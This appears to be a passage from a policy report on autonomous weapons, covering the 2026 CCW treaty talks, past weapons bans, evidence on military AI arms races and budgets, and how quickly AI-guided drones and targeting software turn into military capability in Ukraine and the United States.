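In October 2026, the month before the CCW's five-yearly review conference, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. Support has not grown since 2023, when the committee's first resolution on the subject won 164 votes (the 2025 resolution won 156), but the request has become stronger. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW to finish its work "with a view to future negotiation", as quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2025). The 2026 resolution called on states to negotiate an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by the Turkish outlet Anews. Keeping this level of support for a stronger request is some progress, but the votes don't commit any state to sign a treaty.

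The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Several formal meetings early in the week were cancelled because Russia objected over procedure, and the talks ran past four in the morning on 21 November. The conference's president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate".

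The 128 parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument. The expert group will do this in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Any decision to make it binding will still need consensus.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The mandate goes further than the previous one, which covered only elements of an instrument, because it covers the instrument itself. The parties have not settled the main dispute, and the states that opposed binding rules in 2026 can oppose them again in 2028.

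### Why some weapons bans hold

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre use past attempts to limit weapons to explain why some worked. Whether states want a limit depends on the weapon's military value and how horrible it seems. The limit's feasibility depends on how clear the rule is, whether armies can avoid breaking it by accident, whether states can verify each other's compliance, and how many states must take part.

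States' willingness to give up a weapon usually depends more on how useful it is than on how horrific it is. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but states have been much more willing to give up chemical weapons because they are less useful.

The ban on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent, partly because it is a protocol to the CCW. States adopted it in 1995, before armies had come to depend on such lasers, and it has held so far. Deliberately blinding people seemed cruel, and armies had other ways to disable an enemy. The protocol bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, rather than setting a limit on power that engineers would soon have exceeded.

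Early limits on submarines and bombing failed. Germany at first tried to follow the surfacing rule described earlier, but even a lightly armed merchant ship could threaten a submarine that obeyed it. A 1907 convention banned the bombing of "undefended" cities, on the mistaken assumption that defences could stop most bombers.

Britain and Germany began the Second World War by avoiding each other's cities. Both wanted this limit, but an accident ended it. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz.

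Autonomous weapons look more like submarines and bombers than like lasers, because they have obvious military value. A drone that can finish its attack alone is much harder to stop by jamming its radio link. Stop Killer Robots reports that autonomous weapons are already on the battlefield in Ukraine, so the chance to ban them before armies rely on them may be disappearing. The proposed treaty has a stronger case on horror, at least for machines that hunt people.

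Lamberth and Scharre find that armies comply better with complete bans than with rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, which favours one half of the treaty over the other. The ban on autonomous weapons that target people is fairly simple, but the rule about military objectives by nature is closer to the old limits on bombing, which allowed attacks on some targets and not others. Unlike the laser precedent, the expert group's definition depends on what a weapon can do instead of what its designers intended. That makes it harder for a government to escape the rules by claiming an innocent purpose, but it brings many more weapons within them.

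Accidents may be the most serious weakness. An autonomous weapon could mistake a group of people for a vehicle, and the other side would have no way to know it was a mistake. If Maas is right that such failures are unavoidable, incidents like the raid on London would keep happening under the treaty. It would need a way for states to report and explain failures before anyone retaliated.

Besides the trade-off between inspection and secrecy, verification is hard because a drone that chooses its own targets can look identical to one that doesn't, and an army could change the software after the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting things that outsiders can see, for example by banning all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Such a ban would be easier to check, but armies would have to give up a weapon they now use in large numbers.

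The treaty is also harder to achieve because many states would have to join. The two superpowers could settle most Cold War agreements between themselves and then bring in other countries. But many states can build or buy autonomous weapons, and each one that stays outside the treaty gives its neighbours a reason to stay out too.

These factors explain past bans better than they predict new ones, because a weapon's value is easier to recognise after a ban has collapsed than before, and nobody has shown how much weight each factor deserves. They still suggest that a flat ban on targeting people has better prospects than detailed rules for everything else.

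Lamberth and Scharre also find that it makes little difference whether an agreement is legally binding. States broke binding rules on poison gas in the First World War, while the non-binding Missile Technology Control Regime has had some success. States usually keep to a limit because they fear that their enemies will respond in kind. The political scientist James Morrow studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. On this evidence, the dispute over the word "negotiate" matters less than whether rivals expect each other to comply. A binding treaty may still help in democracies, where domestic institutions can make a government slower to abandon its promises.

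### A treaty without the leading powers

Campaigners answer that the willing states should go ahead on their own. They could do so under Article 8 of the CCW, which lets any party propose a new protocol and requires the UN to convene a conference, open to all states, if a majority of the parties agrees. A majority is 65 of the 128 parties, and 66 had said by August that they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots. There might therefore be enough support for a conference, but opponents could attend and demand consensus again.

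The Arms Control Association points out that the General Assembly is another possible forum because it decides by majority vote. South Africa and South Korea, which do not oppose new rules in principle, warned in September against splitting the work between forums.

The landmine ban is the main precedent for leaving the consensus forum. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened its rules on mines but did not ban them, so Canada invited the states that wanted a ban to negotiate one elsewhere, and they finished it the next year. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but Lamberth and Scharre still count the ban as a success. It has no formal inspections, but it requires members to be open about destroying their stockpiles, and it probably helped make the later ban on cluster munitions possible.

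The comparison with landmines has limits, because an army can destroy its mines in front of witnesses but can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a program. The landmine ban has also weakened as European governments have come to fear war. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave it.

Singapore made the main objection in September. It called a binding instrument the "gold standard" but said it would hardly be effective without the states most capable of building autonomous weapons. Hiebert agrees that great powers won't give up a technology that serves their interests, but thinks middle powers should write a code of conduct anyway and keep it ready for when the great powers see its value.

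Singapore's objection applies more strongly to an arms race than to the spread of the technology. A treaty that the United States, Russia and China ignore gives none of them a reason to trust the others, but it could still reduce the number of other states that adopt the technology. In the earlier illustrative model of spread, if 60 of the 100 eventual adopters joined a treaty and kept to it, the pace at the halfway point would fall from 10.5 new adopters a year to 4.2. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the states most willing to sign are often those least likely to buy the weapons anyway.

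## Do states adopt military AI because their rivals do?

Restraint between rivals can slow the spread of military AI only if states buy it because their rivals have it. Researchers usually look for evidence of this in military budgets, since an arms race, as Wallace defines it, requires abnormal growth in spending.

### The spending test with current figures

When Scharre applied Wallace's test in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the best available figure was an independent estimate that the US Defense Department had put $5 billion into AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI's share was still roughly 1 per cent. He called the contest with China an "adoption competition" over which military can make better use of the technology.

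Six months later the Trump administration asked Congress for far more. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) lists $102.5 billion for AI and autonomy in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). That is about 7 per cent of a total request of $1,450 billion. Of the $102.5 billion, $46 billion is for AI computing infrastructure and $53.6 billion for a programme called Drone Dominance. Much of the drone money isn't for AI, since it includes $14.4 billion for defences against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics. Only $4.5 billion of it is specifically for the software and interfaces that let autonomous systems work together.

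The share therefore depends on what one counts. The trade publication MeriTalk reports $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, a total that includes the same $46 billion and systems such as Maven. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) adds $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, such as drones that fly alongside crewed fighters.

| What is counted | Amount | Share of the military budget |
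|---|---|---|
| AI research and development, fiscal 2020 | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| AI infrastructure, AI projects and collaborative autonomy, 2027 request | $53.4 billion | 3.7% |
| AI and joint command and control, 2027 request | $58.5 billion | 4.0% |
| Drone Dominance and all AI items, 2027 request | $102.5 billion | 7.1% |
| The same plus other autonomous and remotely operated systems | $123.1 billion | 8.5% |

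Even the smallest 2027 figure is more than ten times the 2020 one, a growth rate of about 40 per cent a year. The comparison is rough because the 2020 figure covers research and development, while the 2027 request also includes infrastructure and some spending spread over several years. The figures probably miss a lot of AI inside larger weapons programmes. They also leave out private investment, which provides most AI funding, though little of that investment is for weapons.

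### Fast growth from a small base

Growth of 40 per cent a year is far above Wallace's threshold of 10 per cent, but Wallace applied the threshold to a country's whole military budget. A small programme can grow very fast without affecting the total much:

growth of the total = (AI's share × AI's growth) + (the rest's share × the rest's growth)

Suppose AI starts at 0.7 per cent of the budget and spending on it grows by 40 per cent in a year, while the rest of the budget grows by 4 per cent. The total then grows by about 4.3 per cent, which is normal by Wallace's standard. Spending on AI would have to grow by about 860 per cent in that year to raise total growth to 10 per cent. If AI started at 7 per cent of the budget, growth of about 90 per cent would be enough.

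In an extreme example, the administration requested $54.6 billion for the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Working Group for fiscal 2027, about 240 times the $225.9 million the group received in 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Only $1 billion of the request was in the base budget. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that a Senate committee's bill would give the group an additional $3 billion, which is thirteen times its 2026 funding but only 0.3 per cent of the bill.

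The United States comes closest to meeting Wallace's definition in its total budget, since the 2027 request is about 42 per cent higher than the previous year's budget. But AI is not the main cause of the increase, which is about $430 billion. Even if the whole $102.5 billion for AI and autonomy were new money, it would account for less than a quarter of the increase. Without it, the budget would still rise by about a third.

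Much of this increase may never happen. The $102.5 billion is part of a $350 billion package that the administration hoped to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. According to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged in December 2026 that this was no longer the plan, but he still hoped to reach the same total by other means. Without the $350 billion, the budget would grow by about 8 per cent before inflation, which is below Wallace's threshold. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had also described roughly $50 billion for autonomous systems as a one-time investment, so spending would rise sharply for one year and probably fall the next.

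An arms race also needs a second country whose spending surges at the same time. China publishes no figure for military AI. Its announced defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, which is faster than Wallace's normal range but too slow for an arms race. Many outside analysts think its actual spending is higher than it announces. If China's budget is still growing at that rate, multiplying the two countries' growth rates, as Wallace did, gives about 300 with the full American request and about 55 without the $350 billion. The first score is well above the 100 that two states growing at 10 per cent would produce, but it is a false positive of the kind described earlier, because only one side's spending is surging.

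Worldwide estimates don't fill the gap. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that global military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. The worldwide figure for 2022 is lower than the 2020 figure for the United States alone, so the two estimates must count different things.

On current figures, military AI no longer fails the test as clearly as it did in 2021, but most of the change comes from an American budget request that Congress has not funded. Budgets also don't show why a government wants the money. The behavior of particular states is better evidence of their motives.

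### Russia and Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the clearest case of states responding to each other. Jamming breaks the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and both armies have found two ways around it. One is to steer the drone through a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it. Russia began doing this on a large scale in 2024, and Ukraine soon copied it. The other is to give the drone onboard software that can finish the attack after the link fails.

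Russia and Ukraine both adapt their weapons quickly. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) describes how the maker of Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition, responds within weeks when crews report a weakness. Ukraine's Brave1 programme moves commercial technology such as AI vision systems into combat about as fast. Each side also has reason to study the other's equipment. By early 2025, Ukraine had begun using Bumblebee drones, which can carry out the last part of an attack on their own. Russian specialists who examined captured Bumblebees praised the components and warned that the technology would prove effective.

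This is strong evidence that states respond to their rivals, but here they are responding largely to jamming rather than to AI. If Russia gave up onboard guidance but kept its jammers, Ukraine would still want drones that can finish an attack alone, so an agreement that covered only AI would not remove that motive. The fibre-optic cable also shows that AI is only one possible response to a rival.

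The technology and money available to a state partly determine how it can respond to a rival. Ruzic reports that the Lancet used smuggled Nvidia computer modules for autonomous targeting, and that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, funded the Bumblebee. Each side had reason to want onboard guidance because of its enemy, and civilian industry and private money helped make it possible.

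States are unlikely to adapt as quickly in peacetime. Ruzic argues that Ukraine adapts so fast because its survival is at stake, which makes its government, public and soldiers accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years to go from concept to deployment. Two rivals at peace might respond to each other just as reliably, but so slowly that their responses are hard to recognise.

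Other countries also learn from the war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that wars outside the great powers are likely to speed up competition in military AI by showing what works. They do not estimate the size of this effect. They also say that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge. A state that buys AI-guided drones after watching the war may be worried about a rival that has similar ones, or it may just have seen that they work.

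### The United States and China

The United States and China have not fought each other with these weapons, so the evidence comes mostly from what their officials and officers write. The main American document is the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January. In it, Hegseth orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and sets up seven projects. They include new ways of fighting with AI and drone swarms, AI agents for planning and battle management, and access to leading commercial models for three million military and civilian staff. Each project must be ready for a first demonstration within six months.

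A new board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate includes testing and certification where they slow fielding. Scharre feared that talk of a race would encourage this shortcut.

Hegseth writes that military AI will be "a race for the foreseeable future" in which "speed wins", and at one point he uses the phrase "AI arms race". But he refers only to "adversaries", never naming China, and he describes the race as "fueled by" commercial innovation in America's private sector. His 30-day deadline for adopting new models starts when American companies release them, so it does not depend on China's work on military AI.

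Other American documents are more explicit about rivals. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies the spending by citing the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The 2026 National Defense Strategy, however, puts homeland defence and the Western Hemisphere first. Ruzic notes that it demotes China to second priority, whereas the 2022 strategy had called China the "pacing challenge". This demotion came in the same year that the administration asked for a huge increase in spending on AI and autonomy, which fits poorly with the theory that rivalry with China drives the spending. But a government can stop calling a country its main concern and still be determined to stay ahead of it.

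Chinese military writers also watch the West closely. Ruzic discusses two articles that Wang Ronghui published in the military newspaper *PLA Daily* in 2023 and 2025. They concern "dissipative warfare", which aims to throw an enemy's military, political and economic systems into growing disorder. On Ruzic's reading, Wang sees an opportunity in the time that Western armies spend on human approval and certification. If so, the West's caution could give China a reason to automate, whereas in Richardson's model a country arms less when its rival shows restraint. Two newspaper articles are weak evidence for that conclusion about China, and Ruzic acknowledges that the country's decision-making is opaque and that this part of the analysis is inferred from outward signs.

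The order of events doesn't settle the question either. The United States launched Project Maven in April 2017, and China published its national AI plan that July. Three months left little time to write the plan as a reply to Maven, and both governments could see the same advances in machine learning. Officials have an incentive to mention a rival when they want funding, so their statements are weak evidence of what they would do without one.

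### Buyers with no AI rival

Many smaller states buy finished systems for border security or wars at home. Nigeria, for example, has bought armed drones from China and used them against the jihadist group Boko Haram. The drones were useful for this whether or not Nigeria's neighbours had military AI. This demand is unlikely to disappear soon. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one government in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

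In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016), Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann predicted that states would keep using drones against terrorists and domestic opponents. They doubted that drones would be decisive in wars between states, because air defences could shoot them down. The war in Ukraine has made that argument look weaker, since cheap drones can be useful even when the enemy shoots many down. The war doesn't affect their point about internal wars, in which the other side often has little air defence.

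*Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017) comes closest to a statistical test of this question. It introduces the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones among states and uses it to compare two kinds of explanation, a state's interest in having drones and its capacity to get them. States facing security threats, including territorial disputes and terrorism, were more likely to seek drones. But technological capacity also strongly predicted which states would obtain the most sophisticated drones, and both democracies and autocracies were more likely to develop armed drone programmes than regimes that mixed features of the two.

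Neither rivalry nor price alone seems to explain the finding about regimes. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that democracies and autocracies have different incentives. *Drone Proliferation in the Twenty-first Century*, a handbook chapter, offers a possible explanation. Drones remove the risk to pilots, which makes democracies in particular more willing to carry out targeted attacks, and they can help authoritarian governments control their own populations. A state could have either motive regardless of what other states have.

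Their results support both sides of the debate about rivals. The first finding suggests that rivalry matters, because a territorial dispute involves another state. But the neighbour in such a dispute may own no drones, and a state that buys drones to fight terrorists isn't matching a rival's arsenal. The finding about capacity suggests that even a strong motive may not be enough to get the best systems.

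The study also dates from May 2017, so its data are more than nine years old. They predate capable language models and the full-scale war in Ukraine, and they concern drones, most of which people flew remotely. Capacity may now matter less for some kinds of military AI than the 2017 results imply. Mishra and colleagues point out that leading companies have dropped their bans on military use, so small states can license general-purpose models. These states may therefore need less technical skill to get started.

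### How to separate rivalry from availability

Restraint on AI alone would probably change little of what Ukraine or Nigeria buys, because Ukraine is responding to jamming and Nigeria to insurgents. Its effect on the United States and China is harder to predict, since each worries about a rival and has a civilian industry that keeps producing better models.

The effect of rivalry can't be inferred from the number of states that have adopted military AI. At the halfway point of the illustrative model of spread, each of the 50 states yet to adopt had a 21 per cent chance of doing so that year, so the expected number of new adopters was 10.5. That number would be the same if 25 of the 50 had a rival that had already adopted, and those 25 each had a 31 per cent chance of adopting while the others each had an 11 per cent chance (7.75 + 2.75 = 10.5). In this second case, having a rival that has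 adopted nearly triples a state's chance of adopting. Without that effect, the expected number of new adopters would be only 5.5.

To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know when each state decided to buy a system, whether its rival already had something similar, and what suppliers were offering and at what price. The date of the decision matters more than the date of delivery, because a state may order a system before its rival gets one and receive it afterwards.

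Two rivals might buy military AI at the same time simply because a new supplier has started selling in their region. A better test would compare all the states that the supplier began serving. If those with armed rivals bought sooner than similar states without them, rivalry would be the likely reason, since they all had the same access. Another test could look at what happens when a secret programme is exposed. A government can't respond to a programme it doesn't know about, so if its orders rise soon after a rival's programme is revealed, while prices and supply stay the same, it is probably responding to the rival.

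Researchers could check whether budgets and deployments in the United States and China change after the other country fields a new system or after companies release better models. That would be difficult because much of the work is secret, and an army can license or download a model without outsiders noticing.

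## How quickly does access become military capability?

An army that downloads a model or buys drones doesn't necessarily become stronger right away. If newcomers need ten years to make good use of military AI, governments have time to negotiate rules and build defences, but if newcomers need only ten months, governments have to do most of that work before they get access. Ukraine's experience suggests that some kinds of military AI become useful quickly, while the American military, with far more money, has spent years struggling to adopt others.

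### Guidance modules in Ukraine

Most drones in the war in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, describes the modules that Ukrainian firms sell to improve them. A typical module is smaller than a bar of soap and contains a chip, software and sometimes a camera. With one widely used system, the VGI-9, the pilot flies to the area, finds a target and locks on. The software then flies the final approach, even if the radio link fails. This defeats the portable jammers that Russian units place around valuable equipment, which reach only 200 to 300 metres, because the drone can lock on from further away.

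The modules are cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its module cost around $50 to $100, while *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives a price of $300. Most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

According to the CSIS study, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. These figures come from interviews, not trials. Bondar spoke to dozens of Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and several people from different organisations agreed on the range, though some of them had a product to sell. Precision also remains low, so a guided drone will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily at the weak point where a hit would destroy it.

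A 2026 trial gives some independent support for the CSIS range. Brave1 and Ukraine's defence ministry asked seven firms to fly drones for 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each firm had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, according to RBC-Ukraine. A module that hits three times in four would pass such a test about 84 per cent of the time, so six passes out of seven is consistent with the CSIS range. But seven firms are too few to rule out a much lower hit rate, and a trial is easier than combat.

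How much an army gains from a module depends on how good its pilots are. CSIS reports success rates of 10 to 15 per cent for most missions with small, cheap FPV drones, and 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots. The average cost of a hit is the drone's price divided by its chance of success. Suppose a drone costs $500, a module adds $300, and a guided drone succeeds 75 per cent of the time. A pilot who succeeds 15 per cent of the time spends about $3,300 per hit without the module and $1,070 with it. A pilot who succeeds half the time spends $1,000 without it, so the module doesn't save money. On these assumptions, the module is worth most to armies with inexperienced pilots, which include most newcomers.

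CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use the module's autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. But a pilot still has to fly the drone to the area and find the target, and Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs roughly three months to become minimally effective. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

Even Ukraine, which is fighting for survival, took years to use AI-guided drones on a large scale. Both sides had turned to drones with machine vision by mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Bondar estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. The military probably fell well short of that share, at least in the drones it used. *Ukrainian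 AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*, in Defense Daily, reports a tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes during 2026. If half of all drone strikes had been AI-guided when the year began, that rise would have required at least a fivefold increase in total drone strikes.

### How designs and lessons travel

Countries that aren't fighting in Ukraine can learn from the war. The US Army's *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025) describes what Russia, China, Iran and North Korea give each other. China denies direct military support, but its exports to Russia of electronics and other goods with military uses have risen sharply since the war began. Ukrainian intelligence says Chinese firms also supply AI software. Iran supplied the Shahed, a long-range attack drone, and in June 2025 Ukrainians found a jet-powered version with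 an onboard computer that could navigate despite jamming. North Korea has sent thousands of soldiers, who can observe how drones are used, but there is no evidence that it has given Russia AI-enabled weapons.

The Army's analysts say this cooperation is still in an early phase. There is fairly good evidence that parts and designs are moving, because trade data record exports and Ukraine captures drones. It is much harder to observe what Chinese or North Korean officers have learned. The analysts also expect any advantage from AI to be "fleeting", because enemies quickly copy one another's software, sensors and countermeasures.

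The United States copies too, and reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed to make its LUCAS attack drone. Steckler reports that the manufacturer, SpektreWorks, may have as few as fifteen employees. SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and its drone was used in combat in the war with Iran less than a year later.

CSIS found that an adversary can reproduce a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the onboard software much harder to reverse-engineer. Encryption doesn't stop anyone from writing an equivalent program, however, and Ukrainian engineers save time and money by building on open-source computer vision.

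### Software for intelligence and targeting

AI can also do work that used to require many analysts. The Ukrainian company Griselda uses it to transcribe intercepted Russian conversations, pick out names and other details, and look for connections between them. Its founder told CSIS that this reduces human labour by an estimated 99 per cent. The founder has a product to sell, but even a much smaller saving would matter to an army short of staff.

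Zvook is a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles. Each station costs about $500. Zvook's AI came from Respeecher, a start-up that had made synthetic voices for Hollywood. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to record enough of its sound to retrain the model, and then updates every station remotely.

The best-documented gains are American. The Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of Project Maven, shows data from many sources on one map, marks possible targets and suggests which aircraft or weapon could strike them. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes the project's founding director, Drew Cukor, as saying that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as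 well as an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000.

An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, said that computer vision had raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000. The official said that adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. Language models let analysts ask questions in ordinary words and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The figures come from this one official, quoted in Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, and do not show how many targets were struck.

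According to Steckler, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. That is about 340 a day, or one-fifteenth of the reported processing rate. Finding targets probably no longer limited the bombing. The limits were more likely aircraft, munitions, human approval and the number of targets worth hitting, which don't increase fiftyfold when software improves.

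How much faster software makes an army depends on the rest of the process, including how long approval takes. Pilots told Steckler that clearance to fire took about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Suppose software cuts target preparation from 50 minutes to 1. If approval takes an hour, the whole process falls from 110 minutes to 61, which is less than twice as fast. If approval takes five minutes, it falls from 55 minutes to 6, which is about nine times as fast. An army therefore gains much more speed from the software if it also relaxes human control, and people who fear an arms race in speed worry that armies will be tempted to do so.

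Speed also didn't win the war. Steckler judges that the bombing of Iran has produced few favourable results, and compares it to Vietnam, where the numbers of sorties and bombs were a notoriously poor measure of success.

A newcomer would gain less from the same program. The version used by the American command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and most armies have nothing similar. They can buy some of this data, as Ukraine does with commercial satellite imagery, but they would still need enough aircraft or missiles to act on what they found.

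Changing the software can be slow as well. In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department couldn't easily switch on other models because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work. That makes it much harder to meet the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models.

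### Why drones still need pilots

Progress in physical autonomy has been slower. Every uncrewed system in Ukraine still needs at least one pilot and often a crew, according to Steckler. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* finds that nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission alone, from planning the route to choosing how to strike. Russia has come closest with its V2U.

Part of the difficulty is that a small drone has to carry its own computer and battery, whereas targeting software can run on large computers, and a person can check its results before anyone acts on them. The best object-detection models perform roughly 30 per cent worse on a small drone's hardware than in the laboratory. Models that can reason about a scene, for example to judge whether a tank is already wrecked, are too slow to be useful in battle.

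Armies also have too little data. Waymo, the American self-driving taxi company, has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, yet it still uses remote staff to help cars in difficulty. No army has comparable data for its next battlefield, where the enemy will also use smoke, decoys and camouflage to fool the machine. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* gives the example of a drone that flies 200 kilometres by itself. An error on the way could turn it against civilians or its own side.

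Larger aircraft can carry more of the sensors and computing power that autonomy requires. Steckler thinks capable autonomy is probably close for the YFQ-44A, an American drone designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, but that small, expendable drones still need major advances. For some years, armies may have many cheap drones flown by remote pilots and a few expensive autonomous ones. If so, cheap drones will spread widely, but only states that can afford large aircraft will have the most autonomous ones.

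### Eight barriers in the American military

Money alone doesn't remove most of the obstacles to adopting military AI. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, divides the obstacles into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units and human oversight.

The Army's attempt to pair drones with Apache helicopters shows how culture and integration can make it hard for a military to use technology it already has. The pairing worked in Iraq in 2006, where the commander of the aviation brigade said that it raised mission success from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. The Army was slow to change how it used drones, but from 2014 it tried to repeat this success by putting an older drone, the Shadow, under the command of Apache units. The Shadow took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the Apaches could handle,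 and the helicopter crews were too busy to manage it. Some units stopped taking their Shadows on combat deployments. The Army was also slow to admit that the change had failed. It continued the programme until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron the top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the idea.

Bureaucracy hampered the Replicator Initiative. The Pentagon launched it in 2023 to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but by the August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, loitering munitions that cost roughly $100,000 each. Replicator had no budget of its own, so it relied on money from the armed services, which insisted on their existing contracting arrangements. A committee of officers chose the aircraft, though some of the officers may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. Two offices then managed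 the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and the other for its munition.

Testing can take years even when the first flight comes quickly. The Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter, flew about a year after its 2012 contract, but the Navy didn't have clearance to operate it until 2019. In 2024, the Navy decided to give it up. Skipping tests isn't a good solution, though. The Switchblade performed poorly in Ukraine partly because its early testing hadn't prepared it for heavy jamming.

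These cases come from one country, and Steckler doesn't measure how much delay each barrier causes. Some barriers are worse for the United States than they would be for a newcomer, as Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory predicts for a leading power. American law and policy also limit the use of Chinese components in weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that this makes building drones "literally 100 times more expensive". A state willing to buy Chinese parts avoids that cost.

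War removes other barriers. Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system, but now it can take as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". That works for a cheap drone flown by a pilot, but would be reckless for an aircraft that chooses its own targets. Steckler expects that a total war with a power such as China would weaken most of the barriers in the United States too, but warns that by then it might be too late to build the factories and retrain the force.

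### Knowledge that spies can't steal

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, two specialists in military technology, offer a more general reason to expect slow spread. In *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), they argue that weapons have become so much more complex since the late nineteenth century that they are now harder to copy, despite globalisation and computer espionage. They therefore reject the common view that latecomers can close the gap cheaply by copying the leader. The article compares Germany's naval race against Britain before the First World War with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters.

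In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), Gilli and Gilli argue that an imitator needs a far more advanced industrial base than in the past. It also needs tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't fully write down. In a modern weapons programme, this knowledge is spread among a huge number of engineers and workers. Writing in War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and colleagues as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". A stolen blueprint may not explain how to cast a turbine blade without impurities, and a tiny flaw can destroy an engine. China had worked on one type of jet engine since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on engines in a decade, yet in 2019 its most advanced ones were still exploding in ground tests.

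However, stealth may be an outlier, as Horowitz believes. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), Gilli and Gilli themselves call its slow spread remarkable, since the science behind it dates from the nineteenth century. A reply, *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), objects that they say little about the arms trade, through which states can buy weapons they could never copy. It adds that governments negotiate treaties against proliferation because technical barriers aren't high enough.

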